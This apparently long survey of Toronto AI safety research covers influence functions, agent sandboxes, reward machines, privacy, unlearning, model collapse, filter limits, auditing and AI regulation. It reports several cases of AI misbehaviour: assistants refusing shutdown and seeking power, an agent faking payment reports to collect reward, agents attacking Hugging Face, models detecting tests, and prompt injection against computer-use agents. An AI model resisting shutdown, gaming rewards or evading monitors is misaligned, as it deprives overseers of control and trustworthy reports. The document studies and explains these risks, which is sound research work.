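Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It extends K-FAC, which Grosse and James Martens had devised in 2015 to speed up training. It simplifies the matrix in four steps:

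1. It replaces the true curvature with a close substitute and adds a small constant, so that the inverse always exists.
2. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which breaks one enormous matrix into a separate block for each layer.
3. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the layer's output. Two much smaller matrices can then stand in for the block.
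4. It corrects the scale of the result using measurements from the model.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC needs only three tables of a million entries each. Researchers fit the tables once per model, and each new query then takes only a few matrix multiplications. In tests, the estimates were about as accurate as the older method's and took far less time to compute.

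The other step that took a lot of computation was calculating a gradient for every candidate document. Doing this for a whole training set takes as much computation as the original training. The team compressed the query gradients so that dozens of queries could share one pass through the data. They searched at least 10 million passages this way, but that was only a fraction of the training set, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

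### What larger models learn from

The clearest finding was that larger models draw on text with a related meaning, while small ones draw on text with matching words. The study compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters:

| The assistant's answer | Influential text, small model | Influential text, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to consent to a shutdown | A news report about a government with "no right to continue existing" | A science fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind |
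| Plans to make as many paperclips as possible and defend the factory | The word "paper", over and over | An article on AI that might hide its abilities to protect itself |
| Rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | An online comment containing "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing an AI agent's objectives |
| Says that it wants power and resources | Text about a Minecraft server | An article on machines that would disable their own off switch |

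Each of the large model's answers reflected small contributions from a great many documents rather than a few memorized passages, since influences above 0.1 were rare. Anthropic reported that the middle layers of its models handled the more abstract themes, while the top and bottom layers tracked exact wording.

Surprisingly, the generalization depended on the order of the information. The sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington" helped a model complete it, but a sentence with Washington's name first had almost no influence. The team got a similar result with translation. English sentences followed by their Mandarin versions had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, the same sentences scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

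Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant's alarming answers probably came from imitation rather than planning. This is relevant to the incidents of 2026, which Bengio attributes to both imitation and reward. But the study could only have detected imitation, because it covered pretraining, the stage where models learn to imitate text, and not reinforcement learning. The models it analysed were also smaller than the one that gave the answers. The researchers call their evidence against planning weak, because an ability to plan might come from so many documents that none would stand out.

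The team did not check the estimates behind any of these results against real retraining. It used a substitute, which measures how the parameters would change if the finished model had to do better on one document while staying close to its present weights and outputs. Because this describes a small change to a trained model, it would miss any sudden reorganization during training.

### Influence functions since 2023

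A mostly Toronto group that included Grosse and McIlraith has since tested a method that starts from EK-FAC's estimate and refines it over a few hundred steps (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*). The correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging over several trained copies of a model often raised the correlation to 0.6. For one type of network common in image recognition, it rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

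Other researchers have used the technique to work out what data providers deserve for their contributions, as in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024). Its best application to safety so far concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. It then gave misaligned answers to about 45 per cent of unrelated questions. They removed a fifth of the examples and trained it again:

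| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The scores therefore identified influential examples better than a filter for harmful text did. But removing the worst fifth lowered the rate by only five points, so a developer could not have repaired this model by deleting a few documents. The most influential examples also differed between models.

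*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions more strictly. The researchers trained one model with, and one without, the sentences that had a certain feature, such as the grammar of "the boy hurt himself". If the second model lacked the corresponding skill, they knew those sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions found them. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the feature itself. The paper also cites earlier work in which a plain keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that stated a fact.

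Influence functions estimate how much a training document affected a model's answer, but they may pick out documents that share the query's language or topic instead of the trait of interest. A question about bad career advice, for example, is also in English and about careers. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which has one author from the University of Toronto, measures a document's effect on a concept inside the model instead of on one answer. It reports that some shortcuts based on this idea run more than 20 times faster than methods that use gradients. For now, influence functions are better at suggesting which documents to examine than at proving that a document caused a behaviour.

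Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes Grosse's next project, which aims to identify the properties of a model that a stage of training has changed, and to estimate the probability of rare behaviours such as carrying out a malicious plan. Developers would need both kinds of information to argue convincingly that a powerful model was safe.

### An emulated world for agents

Influence functions explain behaviour that researchers have already noticed. To find dangerous behaviour in an agent, they have to let it act, which is risky with a real bank account and laborious with a replica. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues, including Maddison, proposed a less laborious method in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. Their system, ToolEmu, uses a language model to simulate the agent's tools.

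A researcher writes a description of a tool, such as a banking program that lists invoices and makes payments. When the agent calls the tool, the emulator invents a plausible response. If the user has asked the agent to pay the plumber, the emulator might return two invoices from different plumbers. A careless agent might pay both instead of asking which one the user meant. The emulator also has an adversarial mode, in which it looks for situations where the agent is likely to fail. A separate language model then reads the record and grades the harm.

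The first version of ToolEmu had 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9 per cent of the cases, according to the automatic grader. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified would be genuine in the real world. If that share held for the safest agent, its true failure rate would have been about 16 per cent, plus any failures the grader missed. The agents ran on models from 2023, so these rates are out of date. The reviewers' finding is still useful as a rough guide to how far to trust tests in which a language model simulates the environment.

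Later tools automate more of the work. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Bloom, released in December, generates sets of tests for a behaviour the researcher chooses. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios in January 2026 and better ways to stop models from realizing they are in a test. By March Anthropic was measuring how easily its test records could be told apart from real use, and trying to make them more realistic by giving the testing agent resources from real deployments.

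This addresses the main weakness of ToolEmu's approach. An invented bank may contain details that no real bank would, and a model that notices them may behave better than it would in real use. But emulation has the advantage that no real program carries out the agent's commands, which matters more after the break-ins of 2026.

### Rewards with a memory

McIlraith studies an earlier stage of the problem, how to tell a system what to do. In reinforcement learning, programmers usually write a reward function that scores the agent's current situation. That is awkward for the instruction "fetch a coffee and bring it to the office", because the agent should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it has already collected the coffee.

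In 2018 McIlraith, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, a diagram of a task's stages with rules for moving between them. If the task is to bring coffee to an office, the machine starts in a "no coffee" stage. Picking up a cup moves it to "has coffee", and reaching the office from there earns the reward. Another rule could end the task without a reward if the agent breaks a vase. The agent has access to the diagram, so it learns faster than one that has to learn by trial and error what earns the reward. People can also read the diagram and notice if a rule is missing, such as the one about the vase.

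A reward machine could give a clearer goal to the bank's agent that alters records to make overdue loans disappear. The designer could reward the agent only when a payment arrives and the loan then closes. But a program has to report the payment, and an agent that could fake that report would still collect the reward.

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), McIlraith, Toryn Klassen and Parand Alamdari argue that a system serving people with conflicting preferences should be judged over a period, not one decision at a time. Suppose a care home's AI system chooses the evening activity, and six residents want films while four want cards. If it satisfies the most people each evening, the card players never get their choice. Over ten evenings, it could instead offer cards four times, but to do so it has to keep track of who has missed out.

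The care home's residents might also change their minds. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), by other researchers, argues that values evolve with social and environmental influences, and that AI systems may need to adapt, for example as people come to care more about sustainability. This is harder than taking turns, because an AI system that persuaded people to change their values and then followed the change would be reinforcing its own influence.

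### Do groups of models cooperate?

Jin studies what happens when AI agents have to deal with one another. Before she joined the Toronto faculty, she and Giorgio Piatti led a team that built a simulation of shared resources, reported in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they leave double each month, up to that limit.

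If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can fish indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake. Most of the models tested destroyed the resource, and the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

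Another experiment used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a common fund. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents start with ten tokens each, and the organizers triple the fund and divide it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 30 tokens. One agent that keeps its tokens while the rest contribute gets 37, but if all keep their tokens, each has 10. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Jin and her co-authors let players pay to punish or reward one another. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated poorly, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high.

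Better reasoning does not necessarily make models selfish. A model may contribute nothing because it recognizes a textbook game and gives the textbook answer. The o1 series is also old, and newer models may behave differently. Even models from the same country differ, according to *Not a Monolith* (2026), which compares systems from several Chinese companies.

The games seem to measure something useful. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that how models play them predicts how well teams of those models do scientific work. But cooperation isn't always desirable. OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic found that teams of agents could be more effective but less aligned than single agents, so a safety test of one agent may not predict what a group will do.

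### From equations to institutions

Duvenaud built his reputation on machine learning methods. His best-known paper, on neural ordinary differential equations, won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. It replaced a network's fixed stack of layers with a continuous process that an equation solver could compute. His other work included designing molecules and estimating gradients.

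From June 2023 to October 2024, Duvenaud led a team of five at Anthropic that built tests the company had promised in its safety policy. While there, he co-wrote several studies of how models might mislead the people overseeing them. Since then he has worked mainly on what he calls "civilizational alignment", which MATS's page on him describes as keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests once machines match human abilities. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he wrote with Krueger and others, is part of this work.

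Duvenaud has also organized workshops that include people from outside computer science. At one of them, Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar, compared AI systems with corporations, which society must also constrain to act in the public interest (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud described a future in which people come to see supporting "legacy" humans as wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. This scenario is speculative, and nobody can test it as he could test the equation solvers in his earlier work.

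Some of Duvenaud's recent work is empirical. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 conference paper by Mrinank Sharma, Duvenaud and two colleagues, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but that still means many people when millions use the product. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly. The study couldn't show what happened to those users afterwards.

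### Professors with company posts

Only Anthropic could have supplied those conversations. Grosse also needed the company's models for his 2023 study. He told an audience that year that he did the work as a visiting researcher at Anthropic, with two of his students who were working there (Grosse (2023), in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*). He has since joined Anthropic's staff.

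The university gets access to models, its professors learn which problems appear in the most capable systems, and their students get experience and jobs. A former doctoral student of Grosse and Hinton is now a research scientist on Anthropic's alignment team, according to his University of Toronto page. Grosse also supervises newcomers through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, in a Toronto-based group, according to MATS's *Roger Grosse*.

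The same arrangement takes talent out of the university. A student who joins a company does not go on to train other students in Canada, and a professor on leave has less time for those who remain. It also affects what professors study. A professor who works on a company's model will probably choose questions the company will let him publish on, even if nobody tells him to drop a question.

Other scientists also have trouble checking the results, because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the 2023 study on the same model and data. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on GPT-2-type models because their method requires training each model more than once. Readers have to take more on trust than they would with most university research, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

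Besides his ties to Anthropic, Duvenaud advised Cohere from January 2021 to June 2023, assessed start-ups for the investment firm Radical Ventures from December 2019 to June 2023, and co-founded a drug design company. He publishes the dates of these jobs with his grants, which include a federal chair worth C$750,000 in 2021 and renewed for the same amount in 2026. This lets others judge his independence when he advises Ottawa on AI safety. His later work gives little reason to think that company jobs have made him friendlier to the industry, since he argues that competition among AI companies could cause people to lose control of their future.

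Researchers without a company job can do some of this work on open models. Paulo and colleagues ran their main experiments on OLMo 3, which anyone can download, so others can repeat them. The model has 7 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as the largest model Grosse studied at Anthropic in 2023.

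## Machine learning security and privacy at the University of Toronto

Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto comes to AI from computer security, a field older than alignment research and more concerned with malicious people. Papernot is a professor of engineering and computer science and co-directs the research program that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot*. Like several of his Toronto colleagues, he has a company tie, in his case to Google DeepMind. His frequent collaborators include David Lie, the director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute.

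### Why security researchers assume an adversary

Alignment researchers mostly ask whether a system does what its designers and users want, and they look for the cause of failures in how developers trained it. Security researchers start by assuming that someone wants the system to fail. They write a "threat model", a description of who the attacker is and what the attacker knows, can do and wants.

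If a chatbot's filter wrongly passes one dangerous request in 10,000, and 1,000 people each make one such request by accident, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one gets through. A determined attacker can keep trying until something works and then tell others how to do it, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of how safe the filter is. The same problem weakens the argument that a guardrail's errors are unlikely to coincide, because an attacker chooses which errors to trigger.

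Thomas Ristenpart, who joined the university in 2026, co-wrote a 2016 paper on how an attacker may be able to steal a model's parameters without breaking into anything, by using the service that sells its predictions (University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*). For example, if a bank's scoring formula has 20 weights and a constant, a rival can submit 21 well-chosen applications and solve the resulting 21 equations for the weights and the constant.

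Assuming an adversary isn't always right, though. A teenager in distress is usually not trying to defeat Mila's suicide filter, so a filter that misses one harmful reply in nine can still do a lot of good. The same miss rate would be close to useless against someone who was trying to build a weapon. The Toronto results differ in whom they guard against and in what kind of harm they bear on:

| Research | Adversary | Main bearing |
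|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Someone who studies a model to learn about the people in its training data | Privacy |
| Machine unlearning | None in the original method, which assumes an honest company | Privacy, and to some extent copyright |
| Model collapse | None | Quality of later models, and their fairness to minorities |
| Limits of output filtering | A user who wants dangerous help | Catastrophic risk through misuse |
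| Auditing and verification | The company under audit | Fairness and privacy now, possibly catastrophic risk later |

### Differential privacy

Models can memorize parts of their training data, so a person who questions a model may learn something about an individual whose record helped to train it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one record can affect the result. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

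P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values make it stronger. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, and developers normally set it well below one divided by the number of records.

If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Apart from the small allowance δ, this means that including your record makes any particular result at most 65 per cent more likely than leaving it out would. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a woman's record is in a cancer hospital's training data. Studying the model, by any method, should raise that estimate to no more than about 15 per cent. With an ε of 8, which researchers often accept for large neural networks, the limit would be 99.7 per cent. Real attacks usually fall far short of the limit, but a limit that high guarantees almost no protection.

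Differential privacy limits only what others can learn about a person because her data was included. If a model trained on thousands of patients links smoking to lung cancer, an insurer can apply that finding to any smoker, including one who never gave the hospital her data.

Before he moved to Toronto, Papernot helped devise PATE, a way to achieve differential privacy. The developer divides the patients among, say, 250 "teacher" models, so that each patient's record trains only one of them. The teachers vote on the diagnosis for a case that is not private, and the developer adds random noise to the vote counts before releasing the winning diagnosis. A "student" model learns only from the released diagnoses. One patient's record can change only one vote, perhaps moving a count from 180 to 179, and the noise hides that change. The more common approach adds noise during training. Both approaches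 make the model lose some accuracy, often more for small groups, because the noise can obscure their few examples.

Privacy accounting has to include everything the developer does with the data. In 2022 Papernot and Thomas Steinke won an award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, for work on the privacy lost when a developer trains several private models and keeps the best one. Choosing among models also uses the data. LawZero's rule against choosing between versions of its Predictor by the consequences of their answers depends on a similar observation.

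### Deleting one person's record

European and Californian privacy laws let people ask companies to erase their data. Erasing a record from a database is easy, but a model may already have learned from it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) counts a record as unlearned only if the possible models and their probabilities are the same as if the company had never trained on it. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard, because it only makes each record's influence small. Removing the influence entirely would require an ε of 0, and then the model could learn nothing from any record.

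The obvious solution is to retrain the whole model without the record. The group, which included Papernot and Lie, proposed a cheaper one called sharding:

1. The company divides its records into separate parts, or shards.
2. It trains one model on each part, and the models share nothing with one another.
3. The models vote on each answer.
4. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model that used that person's record.

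If a million records are split into 20 parts, each model trains on 50,000. Deleting one record then means retraining on 49,999 records instead of 999,999, about a twentieth of the work. The company can save more work by feeding each part to its model in slices and keeping a copy of the model before each new slice. It can then restart from the last copy not trained on the deleted record.

The measured savings were much smaller, because the researchers processed several deletions at once. They used 20 parts with 50 slices each:

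| Task | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, a large set of varied photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Eight random deletions will fall in nearly seven different parts on average, so the company has to retrain about a third of the system. With 39 deletions, only two or three parts are likely to need no retraining. Accuracy fell on ImageNet because each model was trained on too few examples of each kind of object. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures made that loss much smaller.

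Sharding is a poor fit for today's largest language models because few companies would train 20 weaker models instead of one good one. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024), also from Papernot's group, covers the easier case of data used to adapt a finished model. For other training data, researchers mostly rely on approximate methods that push a model away from the unwanted data. Papernot, Sheila McIlraith and Roger Grosse published one in 2026 that uses the same kind of curvature estimate as Grosse's influence functions. These methods need far less computation, but they don't guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

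With the original method, a customer also has to trust the company or see evidence of how it did the retraining. Two different datasets can produce the same model, so she can't tell from the finished model whether the company deleted her record.

Unlearning is less useful for copyright than for privacy. A publisher might force a company to delete a novel, but the model would still have trained on reviews, quotations and fan sites. In 2025 Papernot and colleagues showed that language models could complete some passages word for word even after being retrained from scratch without them. Unlearning is even harder to use against catastrophic risk. A developer could delete papers on dangerous viruses, but a capable model might work out much of their content from ordinary biology.

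### Model collapse

Papernot was also one of three supervisors of a widely discussed study of what happens when models train on text that other models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, trained it further on Wikipedia articles, and had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained a second model on that dataset, had it generate another, and continued this way for nine generations. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

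The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from at each point, so lower is better. The model scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real articles. Training on generated text made the score 20 to 28 points worse. In one example, they gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote about architecture, with some errors. By the ninth generation, the answer was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

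Rare things disappear before common ones. If a topic appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the topic. A model trained on those sentences cannot learn about it from them. Shumailov and colleagues call this early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

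They also ran a version that added a random 10 per cent of the original articles at each generation, and performance got only slightly worse. This version trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text, but later work supports the same conclusion.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that new text on the internet adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when the researchers kept the original stories and added each generation's output to them. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data adds one unit of error per generation, so ten generations produce ten units. If the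 data accumulates, generation i adds only 1/i² units, so ten generations produce about 1.55 units and the total never exceeds 1.65.

OpenAI's models, not people, wrote the "original" stories in these experiments. Image models still got worse when data accumulated, though much more slowly. But the main point has held up. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data and that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixing in human data as the standard remedy.

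Researchers still disagree about the milder effects. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that total collapse poses "virtually no present threat", because in a simple model it would take a very large number of generations, though rare material could vanish sooner. Companies now deliberately train on synthetic text and their models have kept improving, which is evidence against the most alarming reading of the Nature paper. But companies select and check that text, whereas the paper tested indiscriminate use.

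*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the loss of rare material would most hurt communities whose languages have little text online, since machine-written text can more easily swamp it. That makes model collapse a problem for responsible AI, but despite its name it has little direct connection to catastrophic risk.

### What an output filter can't do

The group's work on filters matters much more for catastrophic risk, because companies rely on filters to stop their models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether any filter could reliably judge the meaning of what a model writes. They gave three reasons why none can in the worst case:

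- **Programs:** Models write code, and a theorem from the 1950s shows that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave.
- **Hidden meaning:** The same text can mean different things to different readers, and a filter may not know what the recipient knows.
- **Combination:** Answers that are harmless one at a time can add up to something harmful.

The first reason is the weakest in practice because the theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory, as the researchers acknowledge, though checking real programs for malicious behaviour is also very difficult. Under the assumptions of their second argument, a filter would have to allow everything or block everything. That conclusion is too strong for real filters because it requires a filter never to miss, and a filter that stops 99 attackers out of 100 is still worth having.

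The third reason is the hardest to answer, because a better filter doesn't remove the problem. LawZero's researchers face it too, and they have suggested a running risk budget to try to count the combined effect of many answers. A later paper by Glukhov, Papernot and others proposed measuring how much a set of permitted answers reveals about a forbidden question. They found that a strict limit on these leaks also makes a model less useful to honest users, much as a low ε does in differential privacy.

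Other theorists have studied the question, including in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026). Another 2026 paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argues on cryptographic grounds that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards can't always recognize harmful requests. This agrees with Bengio's warning that an agent could defeat a less intelligent monitor.

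No filter therefore lets a company promise that its model can't give dangerous help. A filter can still make such help expensive to obtain, which is why FAR.AI's tests put a price on breaking each model. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling who may use a system and monitoring what they do. A company might, for instance, give detailed answers about pathogens only to laboratories whose identity it has checked. These measures work only for models that the company runs itself, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filter, the monitoring and the identity check.

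The group has since applied the same approach to agents that operate a computer screen, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a January 2026 paper by Hanna Foerster, Papernot and others. The agent's planner writes a complete plan, including alternatives, before the agent looks at any web page. Instructions hidden in a page then can't add new steps, although an attacker may still be able to steer the agent toward the wrong planned alternative. This protects the user against outsiders but doesn't stop a user who wants the agent to cause harm.

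### Auditing a company that might cheat

The group studies how to audit a company that may be dishonest about its model. The auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate or fair, but the company doesn't want to reveal it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique from the 1980s, let the company prove a statement about its model without disclosing anything else.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that lets its model decline to decide when it is uncertain. This is normally a sensible precaution, but a dishonest bank could train the model to report low confidence for one group of applicants and then send them through a slow and discouraging review. The model would still predict correctly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the manipulation.

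The researchers' check compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. If the model reports 60 per cent confidence on a set of applications, it should be right about 60 per cent of the time. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, somebody may have lowered its confidence artificially. A zero-knowledge proof shows the auditor that the confidence scores came from the bank's model. The auditor's test cases have to include the group in question, or the check will find nothing.

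*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published auditing schemes were at least partly vulnerable to a company that tailors its training data to pass the audit, even when its proof is correct. In one experiment, where the company had seen the test data beforehand, its model scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on new data of the same kind. Two of the vulnerable schemes were Papernot's own earlier work with other colleagues, one for fairness and one for differential privacy. Sébastien Gambs, who had served on the Montreal Declaration's scientific team, co-authored the fairness scheme.

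The cryptography worked as designed, but it proved less than an auditor needs. The differential privacy scheme uses no test data, and its proof shows only that the company followed the right training procedure, not that it used honest records. Where an audit does use test data, the proof shows only that the model did well on one set of questions. To fix this, the company has to commit to a model before the auditor chooses the data. A cryptographic commitment fixes the model without revealing it to the auditor, and later proofs can show customers that each decision came from that model. Auditors also need fresh data every time, which rules out the public benchmarks that many audits use.

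Fresh data is expensive, especially if experts have to grade the answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), from Paris and McGill, offers a way to move most of the grading to the company. An auditor working alone would need to grade about 10,000 answers to detect a difference of one percentage point. With this method, the auditor still collects about that many test cases, but the company grades them and the auditor re-grades only about 100, up to a constant factor. The checks are random, so they would probably catch a company that lied about the total.

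Computing power is the other obstacle. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. It proposes running the evaluation inside secure hardware that certifies which model ran, which takes less computation but requires trusting the hardware's maker. Progress has been quick, however. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a September paper on proofs for models with up to 70 billion parameters, which reduces computation by proving only a sample of a model's layers.

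These methods mostly address fairness, accuracy and privacy, and the experiments used much smaller models than those that worry Bengio. The methods could eventually help with catastrophic risk. For example, a government might require a company to prove that it ran a weapons test on the same model it later released, without the company having to reveal the model's parameters to officials or a rival state.

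Such a proof would be only as reliable as the test. Luck and colleagues assume that the audit data resembles the data the model will receive in use. A frontier model that can recognize a safety test breaks that assumption, even if the company is honest. The auditor would need test cases that the model couldn't tell apart from real work, and Anthropic was still trying to produce such cases in March 2026.

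## The Schwartz Reisman Institute and the design of AI regulation

Audits like those designed by Nicolas Papernot's group are useful only if the law requires companies to undergo them and someone decides who may conduct them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society has worked on such questions since 2019. Its best-known proposal would have governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. Weaker versions became law in some US states in 2026, but Canada has not adopted the idea.

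### Directors, fellows and money

The 2019 gift was then the largest in the university's history, according to U of T News' *Landmark $100-million gift to the University of Toronto*. The institute shared the money with the innovation complex and does not appear to publish an annual budget. Its director and his collaborators won a C$5.6 million project grant for research on robust, secure and safe AI, which is separate from the institute's operating money.

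Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and management, became the institute's first director in August 2019 and also took the first Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society. She called technologies "a means to an end" and said the end should be a world that is "better, safer, kinder, fairer for us all" (CanHealth, *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director*, 2019). Kelly Lyons, a professor of information, served as interim director in 2024, and David Lie took over that July. In his announcement, *Advancing AI Safety as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute* (2024), Lie named AI safety as the subject he wanted the whole institute to understand better.

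The institute has fifteen graduate fellows for 2026–27, according to its *What’s Happening*, and eight research leads who run projects and help set its direction. Its recent work includes a white paper on trust in AI, led by Beth Coleman, and a project on racism in Canadian AI systems. In 2026 Lie and Bruce Schneier, an American security expert and visiting fellow, wrote an opinion piece on who should decide when an AI model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic had just made that decision on its own about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

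### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield's approach to AI starts from contract law. In 2018 she and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell published *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which compares an AI system's reward function with an employment contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not state what each side must do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter.

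Reward functions, like contracts, are incomplete. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way, the robot will knock it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because the worker knows that the employer would object, and custom and law supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers cannot rely on writing better rewards alone, and that AI systems also need some way to learn and apply the norms that surround an instruction.

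Economists have also studied what happens when an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure. Suppose a tutor has ten hours with a student. An hour of drilling adds 2 marks, while an hour of discussion adds 1 mark and an interest in the subject that the parents value as much as 3 marks. A tutor on a flat salary who splits the time evenly adds 15 marks, and the total value to the parents is equal to 30 marks. If the parents pay by the mark, the tutor drills for all ten hours and adds 20 marks, but the total value falls to 20. Strong incentives can therefore be worse than weak ones, and reinforcement learning applies very strong incentives.

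The comparison explains why instructions fail, but it is less useful for finding a remedy. A worker who breaks the vase may lose their job, and most workers also care somewhat about other people's property. Bengio pointed out in 2023 that an AI system might know the norm and still have no reason to follow it.

A statute is also an incomplete contract. If legislators write detailed tests for AI models, newer models can pass them and still do harmful things that nobody thought to test for. Hadfield's proposals for regulation are mostly attempts to deal with this problem.

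### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield developed her solution with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate. They released the first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), in December 2019, and a much longer one appeared in a law journal in 2026. The longer version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), identifies two failings in current regulation. Governments lack the knowledge to write technical rules that keep up with AI. When they leave the rules to industry, companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

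Their scheme separates the two jobs:

1. The government sets an outcome, which can be a number or a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy oversight from one of them, and may switch.
4. The private regulators write the technical rules, inspect their clients and penalize violations.
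5. The government checks the results and suspends or withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

In a hypothetical example, Ontario allows driverless taxis at most one injury crash per million kilometres and licenses three regulators. One reviews the cars' software, another collects data from the cars and uses machine learning to find risky driving, and the third limits speeds in bad weather. The taxi companies choose a regulator based on cost and convenience.

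After a year, the clients of the regulator that collects data have driven 40 million kilometres and had 32 injury crashes, a rate of 0.8 per million kilometres. The clients of the regulator that limits speeds have driven 20 million kilometres and had 30 crashes, a rate of 1.5. If their true rate had been exactly at the limit, the chance of 30 or more crashes would have been about 2 per cent. Ontario therefore has good grounds to suspend that regulator's licence, and the regulator's clients must then sign with one of the others.

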